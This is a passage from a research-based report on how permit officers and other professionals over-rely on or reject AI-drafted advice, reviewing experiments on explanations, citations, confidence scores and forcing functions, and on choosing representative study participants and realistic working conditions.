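The caseworkers followed too many wrong suggestions and ignored too many right ones, apparently because they couldn't tell which were which. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. If officials behave the same way, telling them to trust the tool less would make them reject more right drafts as well as more wrong ones, and telling them to trust it more would make them accept more of both.

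People do sometimes adjust their reliance to a tool's quality. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, had over 400 online participants play a game about drilling for oil, with software suggesting where to drill. The players relied more on good advice than on bad, although their stated acceptance of the software varied less with its accuracy. But they saw the oil yield after every click. A permit officer seldom gets such feedback, because most unlawful permits are never brought back to the officer's attention.

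The chatbot did not save time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with it and 38 without. This is weak evidence about permits, where the time saved would come from not having to write the decision.

There are other reasons not to assume the numbers apply in another setting. The suggestions were fixed texts, so participants couldn't ask the chatbot follow-up questions. For each question, experts had picked the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible incorrect one. The answers were multiple choice. Participants were also asked not to use outside tools, so a caseworker could check a suggestion only against memory, while a permit officer can open the site plan. Caseworkers also advise clients, while the agency makes the decision. Some of the ten groups were very small (only seven people saw the chatbot that was 73% accurate), and 37% of all participants failed an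 attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main results because they thought divided attention was closer to real working conditions. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the suggestions, are both long out of date, but this matters less than usual because the researchers set the accuracy themselves. A current model would be nearer the top of the accuracy range, where the plateau is.

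### Why reasons sometimes help and sometimes mislead

Showing people more of a system's reasoning to help them tell good output from bad had disappointing results in early experiments, which predate LLMs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave 3,800 participants predictions from statistical models that worked identically but showed different amounts of their workings. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at guessing what it would predict. However, they were no better at following it when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

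The reasons an LLM gives are arguments for its answer, unlike a view of a model's workings. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such reasons on 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM designed to be wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the LLM.

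| What came with the answer | LLM correct | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with wrong answers is so high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with the LLM whether it was right or wrong, except when they contradicted themselves. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with an inconsistent explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. This is suggestive at best, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the researchers had not planned them. The result still makes sense, since anyone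 could check the Brazil claim against the figures in the explanation.

Differences in how much work it takes to check an output probably explain a good part of the mixed results. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier work with human users, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. Hondrich and Ruschemeier base their idea of verifiability on a similar measure, "verification complexity", a borrowed term for the number of steps a person needs to check an output, such as finding, converting and interpreting information.

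Suppose a draft permit states that "the building complies with the applicable setback requirements". This explanation sounds reassuring but saves the officer no steps in checking the setback. If the draft instead states "required: 3.0 m; measured: 3.4 m, north-east corner, site plan sheet 2", the officer only has to check that corner on sheet 2, which makes a misread figure easier to catch.

Even an explanation like that can't show what the system never checked. Hondrich and Ruschemeier mention COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. Judges did not know that its more than 130 inputs left out the severity of the crime, so they were likely to leave it out of their own risk assessment as well. In a permit draft, a plain list of what the system did and did not check would at least show that nobody has looked at the escape routes yet.

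Whether reasons help readers to catch errors is something researchers can measure. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, sort a model's answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether readers judged it correctly *before* seeing the reasons. They then take the share of correct verdicts after reading the reasons in each group and average the four:

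*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>wrong, missed</sub> + *v*<sub>wrong, caught</sub> + *v*<sub>right, doubted</sub> + *v*<sub>right, accepted</sub>)

An official who approves every answer the model gives gets full marks on the two groups of right answers and none on the two groups of wrong ones, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. If the model is right 90% of the time, a simple count of correct decisions would give the same official 90%.

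Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because of their wrong answers. Training a model on people's preferences seems to be part of the cause. Readers who at first missed an error by one small model recognised it after reading the model's reasons 72% of the time if the model had not yet had this training, and 60% of the time if it had. The researchers suspect that the training makes the reasons for wrong answers more fluent too. Rephrasing the reasons in another style didn't help, but adding information from outside the original answer did, for example a comparison with other attempts at the same question.

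The readers in most of these tests were LLMs. Zhu and colleagues checked them against 19 students on 40 maths problems and call the agreement high, although a kappa of about 0.5 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) usually counts as moderate. The students did slightly worse with the reasons (81%) than without them (84%). None of these tests involved legal texts, but the results are a good reason to remeasure *d*, the share of wrong drafts that officials catch, after a model upgrade, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. The comparison of several attempts is also easy to copy. The system could draft each permit three times and highlight any measurement that differs between the drafts.

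### Links to sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links alone raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10, while explanations did not have both effects. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the LLM was wrong and sources were available, participants who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who didn't. Part of that gap may be because more careful people open links. The experiment also tested the best case, since the sources were real and mostly accurate.

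Links from an LLM are often worse than that. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 5–18% of the web links models gave did not work, and 3–13% were made up. GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many links per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its links failed at twice the rate. These models date from 2025, and a permit tool that links only to the authority's own files and statutes should avoid most of the problem. A short program can catch any remaining dead links.

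A citation with a working link to a relevant page can do more harm than one with a dead link. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw the LLM's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

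Physicians' reliance on the LLM varied greatly with its citations, whether the LLM was right or wrong. When a physician was wrong and the LLM right, the physician switched to the LLM's answer in 77% of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the physician was right and the LLM wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 92% of cases if no citation seemed to support the LLM, but in only 35% if at least one did. That last figure is based on 8 of 23 cases, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the true effect could be much smaller. For instance, physicians who were already wavering may have rated the citations more favorably.

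These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, because a link helps when its source can prove the answer wrong but misleads when the source is on the right topic and doesn't settle the question. In the permit with the misread setback, a link to the three-metre rule in the building code would be correct and would make the draft look well supported. But the mistake is in the measurement, so the useful link goes to the spot on the site plan where the distance is marked. *VArify* (2026) cites a similar finding that even experts on knowledge graphs trusted wrong LLM outputs too much when the outputs came with helpful-looking visualisations.

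Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when the document search found little, and that show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. A building authority can start more simply by recording in the study whether officials open the links.

### Confidence scores

A label such as "92% confident" could in theory help officials decide which drafts to read closely, but the evidence is mixed. Solans and colleagues, reviewing work that predates current LLMs, describe one study in which people relied more on recommendations with a high confidence score, and another in which people followed the system even when it displayed low confidence. For LLMs, Zhu and colleagues expressed well-calibrated confidence in words ("probably", "almost certainly") and found that this did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

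Gosciak and colleagues also note that a confidence score may do little to improve accuracy when people and LLMs make the same mistakes. For example, they might both misread a blurred figure on a site plan. Because the score applies to the whole draft, an officer who sees "70%" knows that something may be wrong but not whether to check the setback, the roof height or the parking spaces. Marking the doubtful measurement would be more useful.

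If an authority does want a confidence score, it should first check on the frozen system that the scores are accurate. About nine in ten of the drafts scored at 90% should be right. Then it can test how officials react to the scores. *What is Human in Judgment?* has a design that would suit this. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, using advice that was either right or wrong and was given with either high or low confidence, in all four combinations. The authority's study needs some wrong drafts with high scores, because without them it can't show whether a high score stops officials from checking the draft.

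### A full draft, a summary or a score

The tool could also produce something less than a finished decision. A full draft saves the most writing, but the official also takes over its choice of words and facts. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners corrected AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind people what is happening in a video. One added the missing detail that a character in the film *Tangled* was hiding, but kept the draft's term "the woman" instead of calling her Rapunzel. Most editors left some subtle errors in place, and location errors were especially hard to spot. For example, one draft wrongly placed a circle around the centre of a whole neuron instead of the centre of one part. A wrong distance on a site plan may be similarly hard for an official to spot.

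The number of edits an officer makes to a draft may be a poor measure of how carefully they checked it, because a good draft needs few changes and an officer who reads every line may change nothing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who revised abstracts for scientific papers changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones, but the difference came mostly from features of the text, such as its readability.

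The effort needed to correct a draft also affects reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. A permit tool could easily create the same problem by accident if one button issues the draft but an official who rejects it has to start from a blank page. The system could instead offer a prepared template for a refusal, or let the official correct one fact and then update the rest of the draft to match.

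A summary leaves the decision to the official but still determines which facts they read first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 278 online participants who rated four Amazon products. Some saw an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews, and others saw it afterwards. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even where the summary had influenced their opinion more. They had little at stake in rating products such as bin bags, so we can't infer the size of the effect in a permit office from this study. But the mismatch between ratings and influence shows why it isn't enough to ask officials which document they relied on.

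A bare score or number gives the official the least to read and check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts first estimated a percentage from a tissue image and then saw an AI estimate. The relevant threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38.

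The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. That rate is low partly because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, where this kind of error was impossible. The same problem affects Chanda and colleagues' figures. Physicians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%, but the rate is 35% if we count only the 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the LLM was wrong.

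None of these experiments compares a draft, a summary and a score on the same files, so they don't show which is safest. For routine permits, a full draft may well be worth the risk. For an application that depends on the official's discretion, such as an exception to the local plan, a summary with open questions would leave more of the thinking to the official, who has to answer for the decision.

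### Deciding before the draft appears

People's judgments tend to stay close to what they read first, so officials could form their own view before they see the tool's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Other versions delay the recommendation or ask the user to consider alternatives.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply showing people an explanation. However, the designs under which people performed better were not the ones they liked and trusted most. Forcing functions also helped some people much more than others, mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking. That experiment predates today's LLMs, and Zhu and colleagues' summary of the research since then is less favourable. In their reading, forcing functions reduce over-reliance without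 making people any better at telling when to rely on the tool. In a permit office, that would mean officials issue fewer bad permits but reject more good drafts.

Asking users to record their own answer before they see the AI's doesn't guarantee that they will keep correct judgments either. The physicians and the pathology experts all did this, and some still gave up correct judgments. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so it remains unclear how much answering first helped. *VArify* also notes that forcing functions make people reflect but don't show them where the error is. For example, an officer who has already decided that the house is fine has no particular reason to look at the second escape route.

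The main objection is practical, because an officer who must work through the whole file and decide before opening the draft has already done most of the work the tool was meant to save.

A reasonable compromise is to ask the officer for a few facts instead of a decision. Before the draft opens, the officer could enter the smallest distance to the boundary, the number of escape routes and the height of the roof, taken directly from the plans. The system then compares these entries with the draft and highlights any differences. This would take a few minutes per file, and it would catch the misread setback even if the officer were not inclined to question a well-written draft. It would not catch errors about facts the officer isn't asked to enter, so the requested facts should cover the most frequent or most harmful mistakes found when the authority tested the system alone.

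No experiment has tried this on permits, so the authority would have to test it like any other feature. The specification should also include it. If the office later drops the step because of a backlog, its officials will be using an untested system.

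## Choosing participants, and how personal characteristics affect reliance

Once the system is frozen, the authority has to choose which officials will test it. Pesch asks for members of the group that will use the tool. A busy permit office will be tempted to send whoever is keen or can be spared, and those people may handle drafts quite differently from their colleagues.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to test an LLM tool for unemployment claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers trained a small open-weight LLM to suggest topics and draft these questions, which the adjudicator could edit. Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, with the tool one week and without it the next. Reviewers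 from the department's quality team compared the questionnaires without knowing which had been written with the tool.

The tool made no detectable difference to average quality, and the four seconds it saved per questionnaire could easily be due to chance. The reviewers also compared the questionnaires that the adjudicators wrote without the tool with those the department had originally sent out on the same claims. They preferred the trial version in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%, so the eight adjudicators did better than the department normally does. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the eight may have been more skilled than average, they had no backlog to worry about, or they took more care because they knew they were in a trial. The first is a real possibility because the department recruited them by interest, availability and managers' choice.

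Differences among the eight adjudicators support the same conclusion. Two of them reported that the tool often showed them topics they would have missed. Their unaided questionnaires were weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. This group is very small, and the researchers defined it by the adjudicators' own survey answers. Still, if a tool mainly helps weaker staff, and managers send their best staff to the study, the tool will seem useless. The opposite mistake is just as easy with a permit tool. If the most careful officers take part, they will catch the errors in the drafts, and the authority may conclude that the tool is safe for everyone.

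### From a staff list to a sample

For this purpose, a sample is representative if its members rely on drafts in roughly the same way as the whole group of future users would. It doesn't have to resemble the town's population or civil servants in general. Nobody knows in advance how each officer relies on drafts, so the authority has to make sure the sample covers groups that are likely to differ in how they rely on them.

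It starts with a list of everyone who will use the tool. This sounds trivial, but it is easy to forget the deputy who handles permits for three weeks each summer, or the head of section who only countersigns. The deputy may well be the person most likely to sign a draft unread. The authority then sorts the list by:

- experience, both in years and with the type of building in question
- role, such as drafting, countersigning or standing in for a colleague
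- size of the authority, if several take part
- attitude to AI

Personnel records cover most of this, but attitudes require a short questionnaire, which the authority should send to everyone on the list before picking participants. It can use existing questions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used seven statements, for example that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, or that it is dangerous.

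Selecting participants by every grouping at once rarely works. Three levels of experience, three roles, two sizes of authority and three attitudes make 54 combinations, and most authorities have fewer permit officers than that. It is more realistic to draw names at random within one or two groupings, such as role and experience, and then check that the sample isn't lopsided on the others.

Small groups may need more than their proportional share of places, or the study will say nothing about them. The analysis then has to correct for this. If *w*<sub>g</sub> is a group's share of all future users and *d*<sub>g</sub> is the share of wrong drafts that its members catch, the figure for the whole authority is

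*d* = Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> *d*<sub>g</sub>.

Suppose 80 of an authority's 100 officers are experienced and 20 are new, and the study tests ten of each. The experienced officers catch 70% of the wrong drafts and the new ones 40%. The plain average is 55%, but the correct estimate for the authority weights each group by its share of the staff, which gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. The authority should also look at the separate figures, since a wrong draft has only a 40% chance of being caught if the applicant's file goes to a new officer.

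The authority should draw names first and then invite those people, instead of asking for volunteers. Refusals can still skew the results. Suppose it draws 20 officers, and the 12 who agree to take part catch 80% of the wrong drafts. If the other eight would have caught only 40%, the true figure for all 20 is 64%. *What is Human in Judgment?* invited 529 West Point cadets through a compulsory course, and 236 of them (44.6%) completed the survey in return for a few bonus points. The invited cadets were a representative cross-section because the course was compulsory, as the researchers argue, but those who completed the survey may not have been.

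### When there are only a dozen permit officers

An authority with twelve permit officers should include all twelve in the study, so that nobody can object that it picked the wrong ones. They don't all have to be away from their desks on the same day. The Colorado adjudicators, for example, handled ten trial claims a week for at least five weeks while their department had a backlog.

Testing everyone still leaves some uncertainty. Each officer handles only a limited number of files, so chance affects the result, and the result applies only to the current staff. If three of twelve officers are replaced, a quarter of the group is untested. One of the eight in Colorado was promoted during the trial and never finished the assigned claims. One unusual officer also has a large effect on the average. If eleven officers catch 70% of the wrong drafts and the twelfth catches none, the average falls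 to 64%, and the remedy is probably to talk to the twelfth officer rather than change the tool.

Twelve people are also too few to compare new officers with experienced ones, or sceptics with enthusiasts. For that, several authorities have to pool their officers, and the number of officers needed depends on the design of the trial. All of them have to use the same frozen system under the same law. In Germany, each state has its own building code, so the authorities have to be in the same state.

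When the partners pool their results, the largest authority can dominate the average. If a city sends 30 officers and six villages send one each, the overall figure mostly reflects the city. A village officer has no colleague nearby to ask about an odd site plan, and so may rely on the draft more or less than a city officer does. The partners should therefore look at the results for each authority, or at least for the villages as a group, before averaging them. If the authorities differ widely, the average is a poor forecast for the next authority that wants to join.

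### Staff councils, consent and fear of appraisal

The study records which errors each officer missed and how long each file took. This looks like performance monitoring to the staff, and it may legally count as such. In Germany, the staff council (the public-sector counterpart of a works council) has a say when a public employer introduces technical equipment for monitoring behaviour or performance. Rules differ in other countries, but it makes sense everywhere to involve staff representatives while the plan can still change. They also know things the project team may not, such as which officers would feel unable to refuse.

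The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and employees are in a weak position to refuse when their boss asks for it. An authority may therefore need a different legal basis for processing the data, and an agreement with the staff council can help set the terms. Voluntary participation protects staff who don't want to take part, but it also produces the kind of self-selected group that the random draw was supposed to avoid.

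Treating the test files as ordinary work can reduce the conflict. The officers drawn for the study complete them in paid time, and someone else takes over part of their caseload. The authority asks for separate consent to anything beyond that, such as interviews. Whether it can require officers to take part depends on national employment law and the agreement with the council. If participation stays voluntary, the researchers should at least record how many people in each group declined and any reasons they give.

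Fear of being appraised affects which officers volunteer for a study and how they work, and both effects make the tool look safer than it is. Officers who suspect that they miss things have good reason to stay away, so the volunteers will probably be better than average. Those who take part may read every page of every file because they think their manager will see the score.

A written promise that the results will play no part in appraisals helps, but it is more convincing to design the study so that managers can't see individual results. Outside researchers can hold the list that links names to results and delete it after the analysis. Managers then see only group figures, and only for groups that meet a minimum size. In an office of twelve, "officers with less than two years' experience" may be one person, so a small authority may have to report only the overall figure. Officers can still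 get their own results in private, which many would find useful.

### Cadets and the public

Researchers would not need to recruit officials if students or online workers behaved the same way. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the friend-or-foe aircraft task, in which participants could switch their answer after advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. They argued that the public could stand in for the military personnel who do this work, since they saw no reason for the two groups to differ on such a task.

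They later ran a rough test of the assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?*, written with Laura Resnick Samotin. They gave the same task to the 236 cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy rounds, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%) don't overlap.

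These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. The study also reports raw rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower, probably because the denominator is all easy rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, including those in which the AI was right. On both measures, the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often.

The reason for the gap is less clear. The researchers think West Point's training in decision-making and AI contributes to it, but say they can't prove it. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadet survey in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77% of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer.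 The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The cadets over-relied on the AI less than the public did, but they were no better at accepting *correct* advice. In the easy rounds in which the AI contradicted them, they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 44.4% of the time, compared with 45.1% for the public. A building authority that tested its tool on students might therefore estimate fairly well how often officers reject good drafts but badly misjudge how often they sign bad ones.

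The groups also reacted differently to information about the adviser. Cadets switched their answer in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. For the young public sample, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. An authority that used this sample as a stand-in for its officers would have wrongly concluded that a notice like "this system is still in testing" has little effect on how careful they are, at least if its officers resemble the cadets.

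The cadets were also students, and none had yet done the job they were training for. The study is therefore good evidence that one kind of stand-in for officials can differ from another, but weaker evidence about working officials.

### Dutch civil servants after a scandal

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the largest experiment with working officials. It includes three studies in the Netherlands, the last one with civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, together with other evidence that contradicted it.

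| Study | Participants | More adherence to the algorithm than to the human expert? | More adherence when the advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The results on automation bias are only partly reassuring, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm *more than to a human expert*. If participants followed wrong advice from both equally often, the test would find no automation bias, even though many of them might have made the wrong decision. A building authority's officers currently decide without a draft from anyone, so the authority has to compare how they decide with an LLM draft and without one. A null result from a comparison with a human adviser doesn't replace that test.

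The right-hand column concerns selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice when it matches a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. In study 2, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human made no significant difference. Similarly, a permit officer might accept a drafted refusal more readily when the applicant has a foreign name. An average error rate would hide this, since the same officer might carefully check refusals for other applicants.

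The civil servants in study 3 showed no such pattern. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused large numbers of parents of fraud, partly using an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. This is plausible, but they had no sample of civil servants from before the scandal to compare with. Perhaps Dutch officials would have resisted the stereotype anyway, because of their training or because they are used to justifying decisions.

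If the scandal was the reason, the effect may fade as people forget it and new staff arrive. An authority that tests its officers a month after a newspaper has exposed a badly wrong AI-drafted permit will find them unusually wary. It should record such events with the results and be somewhat cautious about a good score from that month.

### Expertise and confidence in one's own judgment

Expertise seems to protect people from over-reliance, but less than one would hope. The cadets and the earlier studies in which experts working in their own field showed no automation bias are evidence for this protection. The physicians and pathology experts who gave up correct judgments after seeing wrong AI output are evidence against it. Among the caseworkers whom Gosciak and colleagues tested, years of experience barely predicted accuracy.

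Part of the explanation may be that years of service are a poor measure of expertise. An officer who has spent twenty years handling garages and loft conversions may be a beginner with timber-framed care homes. Asking how many files of a given type an officer has handled in the past year is probably more useful.

Confidence is hard to separate from skill. Horowitz and Kahn used the score in the practice rounds as a measure of self-confidence, because participants saw after each round whether they had been right. People who got none of the five practice rounds right switched their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got all five right. But people with a perfect practice score are both more confident and better at the task, so they should switch less often. In the cadet study, the practice score made no significant difference to whether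 people followed wrong advice.

Confidence can also do harm. In work by Chong and colleagues, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, people with little self-confidence relied more on an AI, while high self-confidence could lead people to reject its advice unfairly. Officers who are certain but wrong may be the ones to worry about. A study can identify them by asking officers how sure they are of a specific finding, such as the distance to the boundary, and checking that finding against the reference decision. A general question about whether they feel confident in their job won't identify these cases.

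### Trust in automation

Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who believed the chatbot was accurate tended to score higher, although one might expect trusting officers to do worse because they accept drafts without checking them. Of the personal characteristics examined, this belief was the best predictor of a high score, even though it was almost unrelated to the chatbot's actual accuracy.

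The likely explanation is that even the worst chatbot (53%) was right more often than caseworkers without one (49%), so following any of the chatbots more often tended to raise the score. The same trust would make a permit officer less accurate if the officer would get 95% of routine files right alone and the tool drafts 90% of them correctly. Whether trust improves decisions depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the person using it, and that comparison differs between new and experienced officers in the same office.

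The evidence on whether trust changes reliance is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a more positive view of AI are more likely to take its advice, and their plot of average switching rates supports this for much of the range. However, in their regressions the coefficient on attitudes to AI is small and negative, and it is significant in only some versions. They also found that telling people how thoroughly an AI had been tested made much more difference to those with above-average trust than to sceptics, who mostly ignored the information.

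In the cadet study, trust did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets and the public had almost the same average trust score (0.61 and 0.59), although one group followed wrong advice less than half as often as the other. An authority can use a trust questionnaire to check that its sample includes both sceptics and enthusiasts, but not to predict who will miss the wrong setback.

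### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They thought people who know nothing about AI would be wary, those who know a little would overestimate it, and those who know a lot would be aware of its limits. Their results fit this pattern. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant switched after advice from an AI.

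| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

If the pattern holds in a permit office, a half-day introduction to AI could move officers from the first column to the second and make them rely on the drafts more. That would be a good reason to run the study after the training that officers will actually receive.

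The pattern is less certain than the table suggests. The figures count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the group at the peak relied on the advice most but did not necessarily make the most errors. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the result for the highest knowledge level rests on very few people. The survey also dates from 2022, when people still differed in whether they had read about AI in the news.

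In the cadet study, AI background had no significant effect on whether participants followed wrong advice. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier result, because the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed an effect that rises and then falls. A building authority probably needs to record only what AI training each officer has had and whether they use chatbots at home.

### Experience with the specific tool

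Officers who have used a tool for months may have learned where it goes wrong, or they may have stopped checking for errors. The experiments provide little evidence about which is more likely, because most last an hour or less. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant change in how often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot over the 45 questions. Caseworkers who had agreed more often before were slightly more likely to agree again, which looks more like habit than learning. How often they used chatbots in general was only weakly related to their accuracy.

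However, people get used to the screen with practice. Caseworkers with a chatbot sped up more over roughly the first ten questions than those without one. Officers should therefore start with some practice files that are excluded from the results, or the study will partly measure how long they take to learn the interface.

Officers who helped to develop the tool have seen its early mistakes and know where to look, so the authority should leave them out of the main sample or report their results separately. In a twelve-person office, this is a reason to involve only one or two officers in development.

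### What stand-ins are good for

Students and online workers can still show an authority that an instruction is confusing, that a link doesn't open or that 30 files are too many for one day. They can also help narrow five screen designs down to two. Leaving this early testing to them means that officials will see the test files for the first time in the study itself.

Some findings have been consistent enough across groups for an authority to plan around them. Wrong output misleads both lay people and experts, and both also reject much correct advice. People's opinions of a tool are a poor guide to its effect on their work, and this is true of officials too. All eight Colorado adjudicators rated their tool as useful, although it improved neither their speed nor the average quality of their work.

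The size of an effect and the influence of a warning, a stereotype or a little knowledge about AI don't carry over from stand-ins to officials. These results differed between the public and the cadets, or between the Dutch samples. An authority therefore can't take *d* from a study of stand-ins, even if they used the same system.

Some stand-ins are closer to the real users than others. Law students who have taken building law know the setback rule, and retired permit officers can read a site plan. If an authority has to use them for part of the study, it should give the same files to a few of its own officers and check whether the results agree. With so few officers, this check can reveal a large difference but may miss a moderate one.

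## Reproducing working conditions, and how they affect reliance

A permit officer with a free morning, ten drafts to check and a researcher in the next room will probably open every site plan. The same officer may not do so on a Thursday afternoon with a backlog and an architect on the phone. A study run in quiet conditions shows how well officers can check drafts, but the authority needs to know how well they will check them during normal work.

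The Colorado trial suggests the difference can be noticeable. Even without the tool, the adjudicators wrote better questionnaires than the department had originally sent, possibly because they had no backlog. A building authority that uses closed files can check its own study in the same way, by comparing the decisions officers make in the study without the tool with those the office made at the time. If the study decisions are clearly better, the participants are probably better than average or the conditions too easy, and the results with the tool will look too good as well.

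### Time pressure and workload

Goddard reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in a doctoral thesis at City, University of London, and published a version of the review with Roudsari and Wyatt. She pooled four studies in which health professionals read heart traces or checked medication orders. Those who saw wrong computer advice made the corresponding mistake in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for those who saw no advice. The pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11–1.44), which is the 26% increase that *Stuck on Suggestions* cites. These figures imply that roughly three in four people who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. In four other studies, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6–11% of cases.

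Goddard's review lists time pressure and workload among the likely causes of over-reliance. Pilots under time pressure looked at less information and diagnosed problems less accurately, and auditors under time pressure relied more on a decision aid. Goddard cites the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute such errors to how people reallocate their attention. People with too much to do pay less attention to whatever seems to be under control, including a tool that usually works.

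TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a hiring experiment that gave participants four minutes to pick three of five candidates, to match the pace of real recruiters. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The article doesn't mention a group with more time, so we can't tell how much the time limit contributed.

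An authority only needs to know how officers perform at the pace they will work at, so it doesn't need to isolate the effect of time pressure. Testing several paces also takes more participants. In her own experiment, Goddard planned to limit some family doctors to 20 to 30 seconds per decision, but dropped the comparison because too few took part.

The pace of work in the study should match the pace expected after deployment. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that employers expect staff to decide faster once they have decision support, while the staff remain responsible for the result. Suppose an officer now spends 90 minutes on a file and finishes five a day. The authority expects the tool to save half an hour per file and plans to raise the target to seven. If the study hands out only five files a day, each officer has two extra hours a day for checking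 that they won't have after deployment. The authority would then be counting the same hours twice, as checking time in the study and as savings in the budget.

Giving officers a pile of files and one deadline for the whole pile creates this pressure more realistically than a countdown for each file. Officers at their desks can spend ten minutes on a garage and two hours on a care home, and deciding which files deserve more time is part of the job.

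### Interruptions and complicated files

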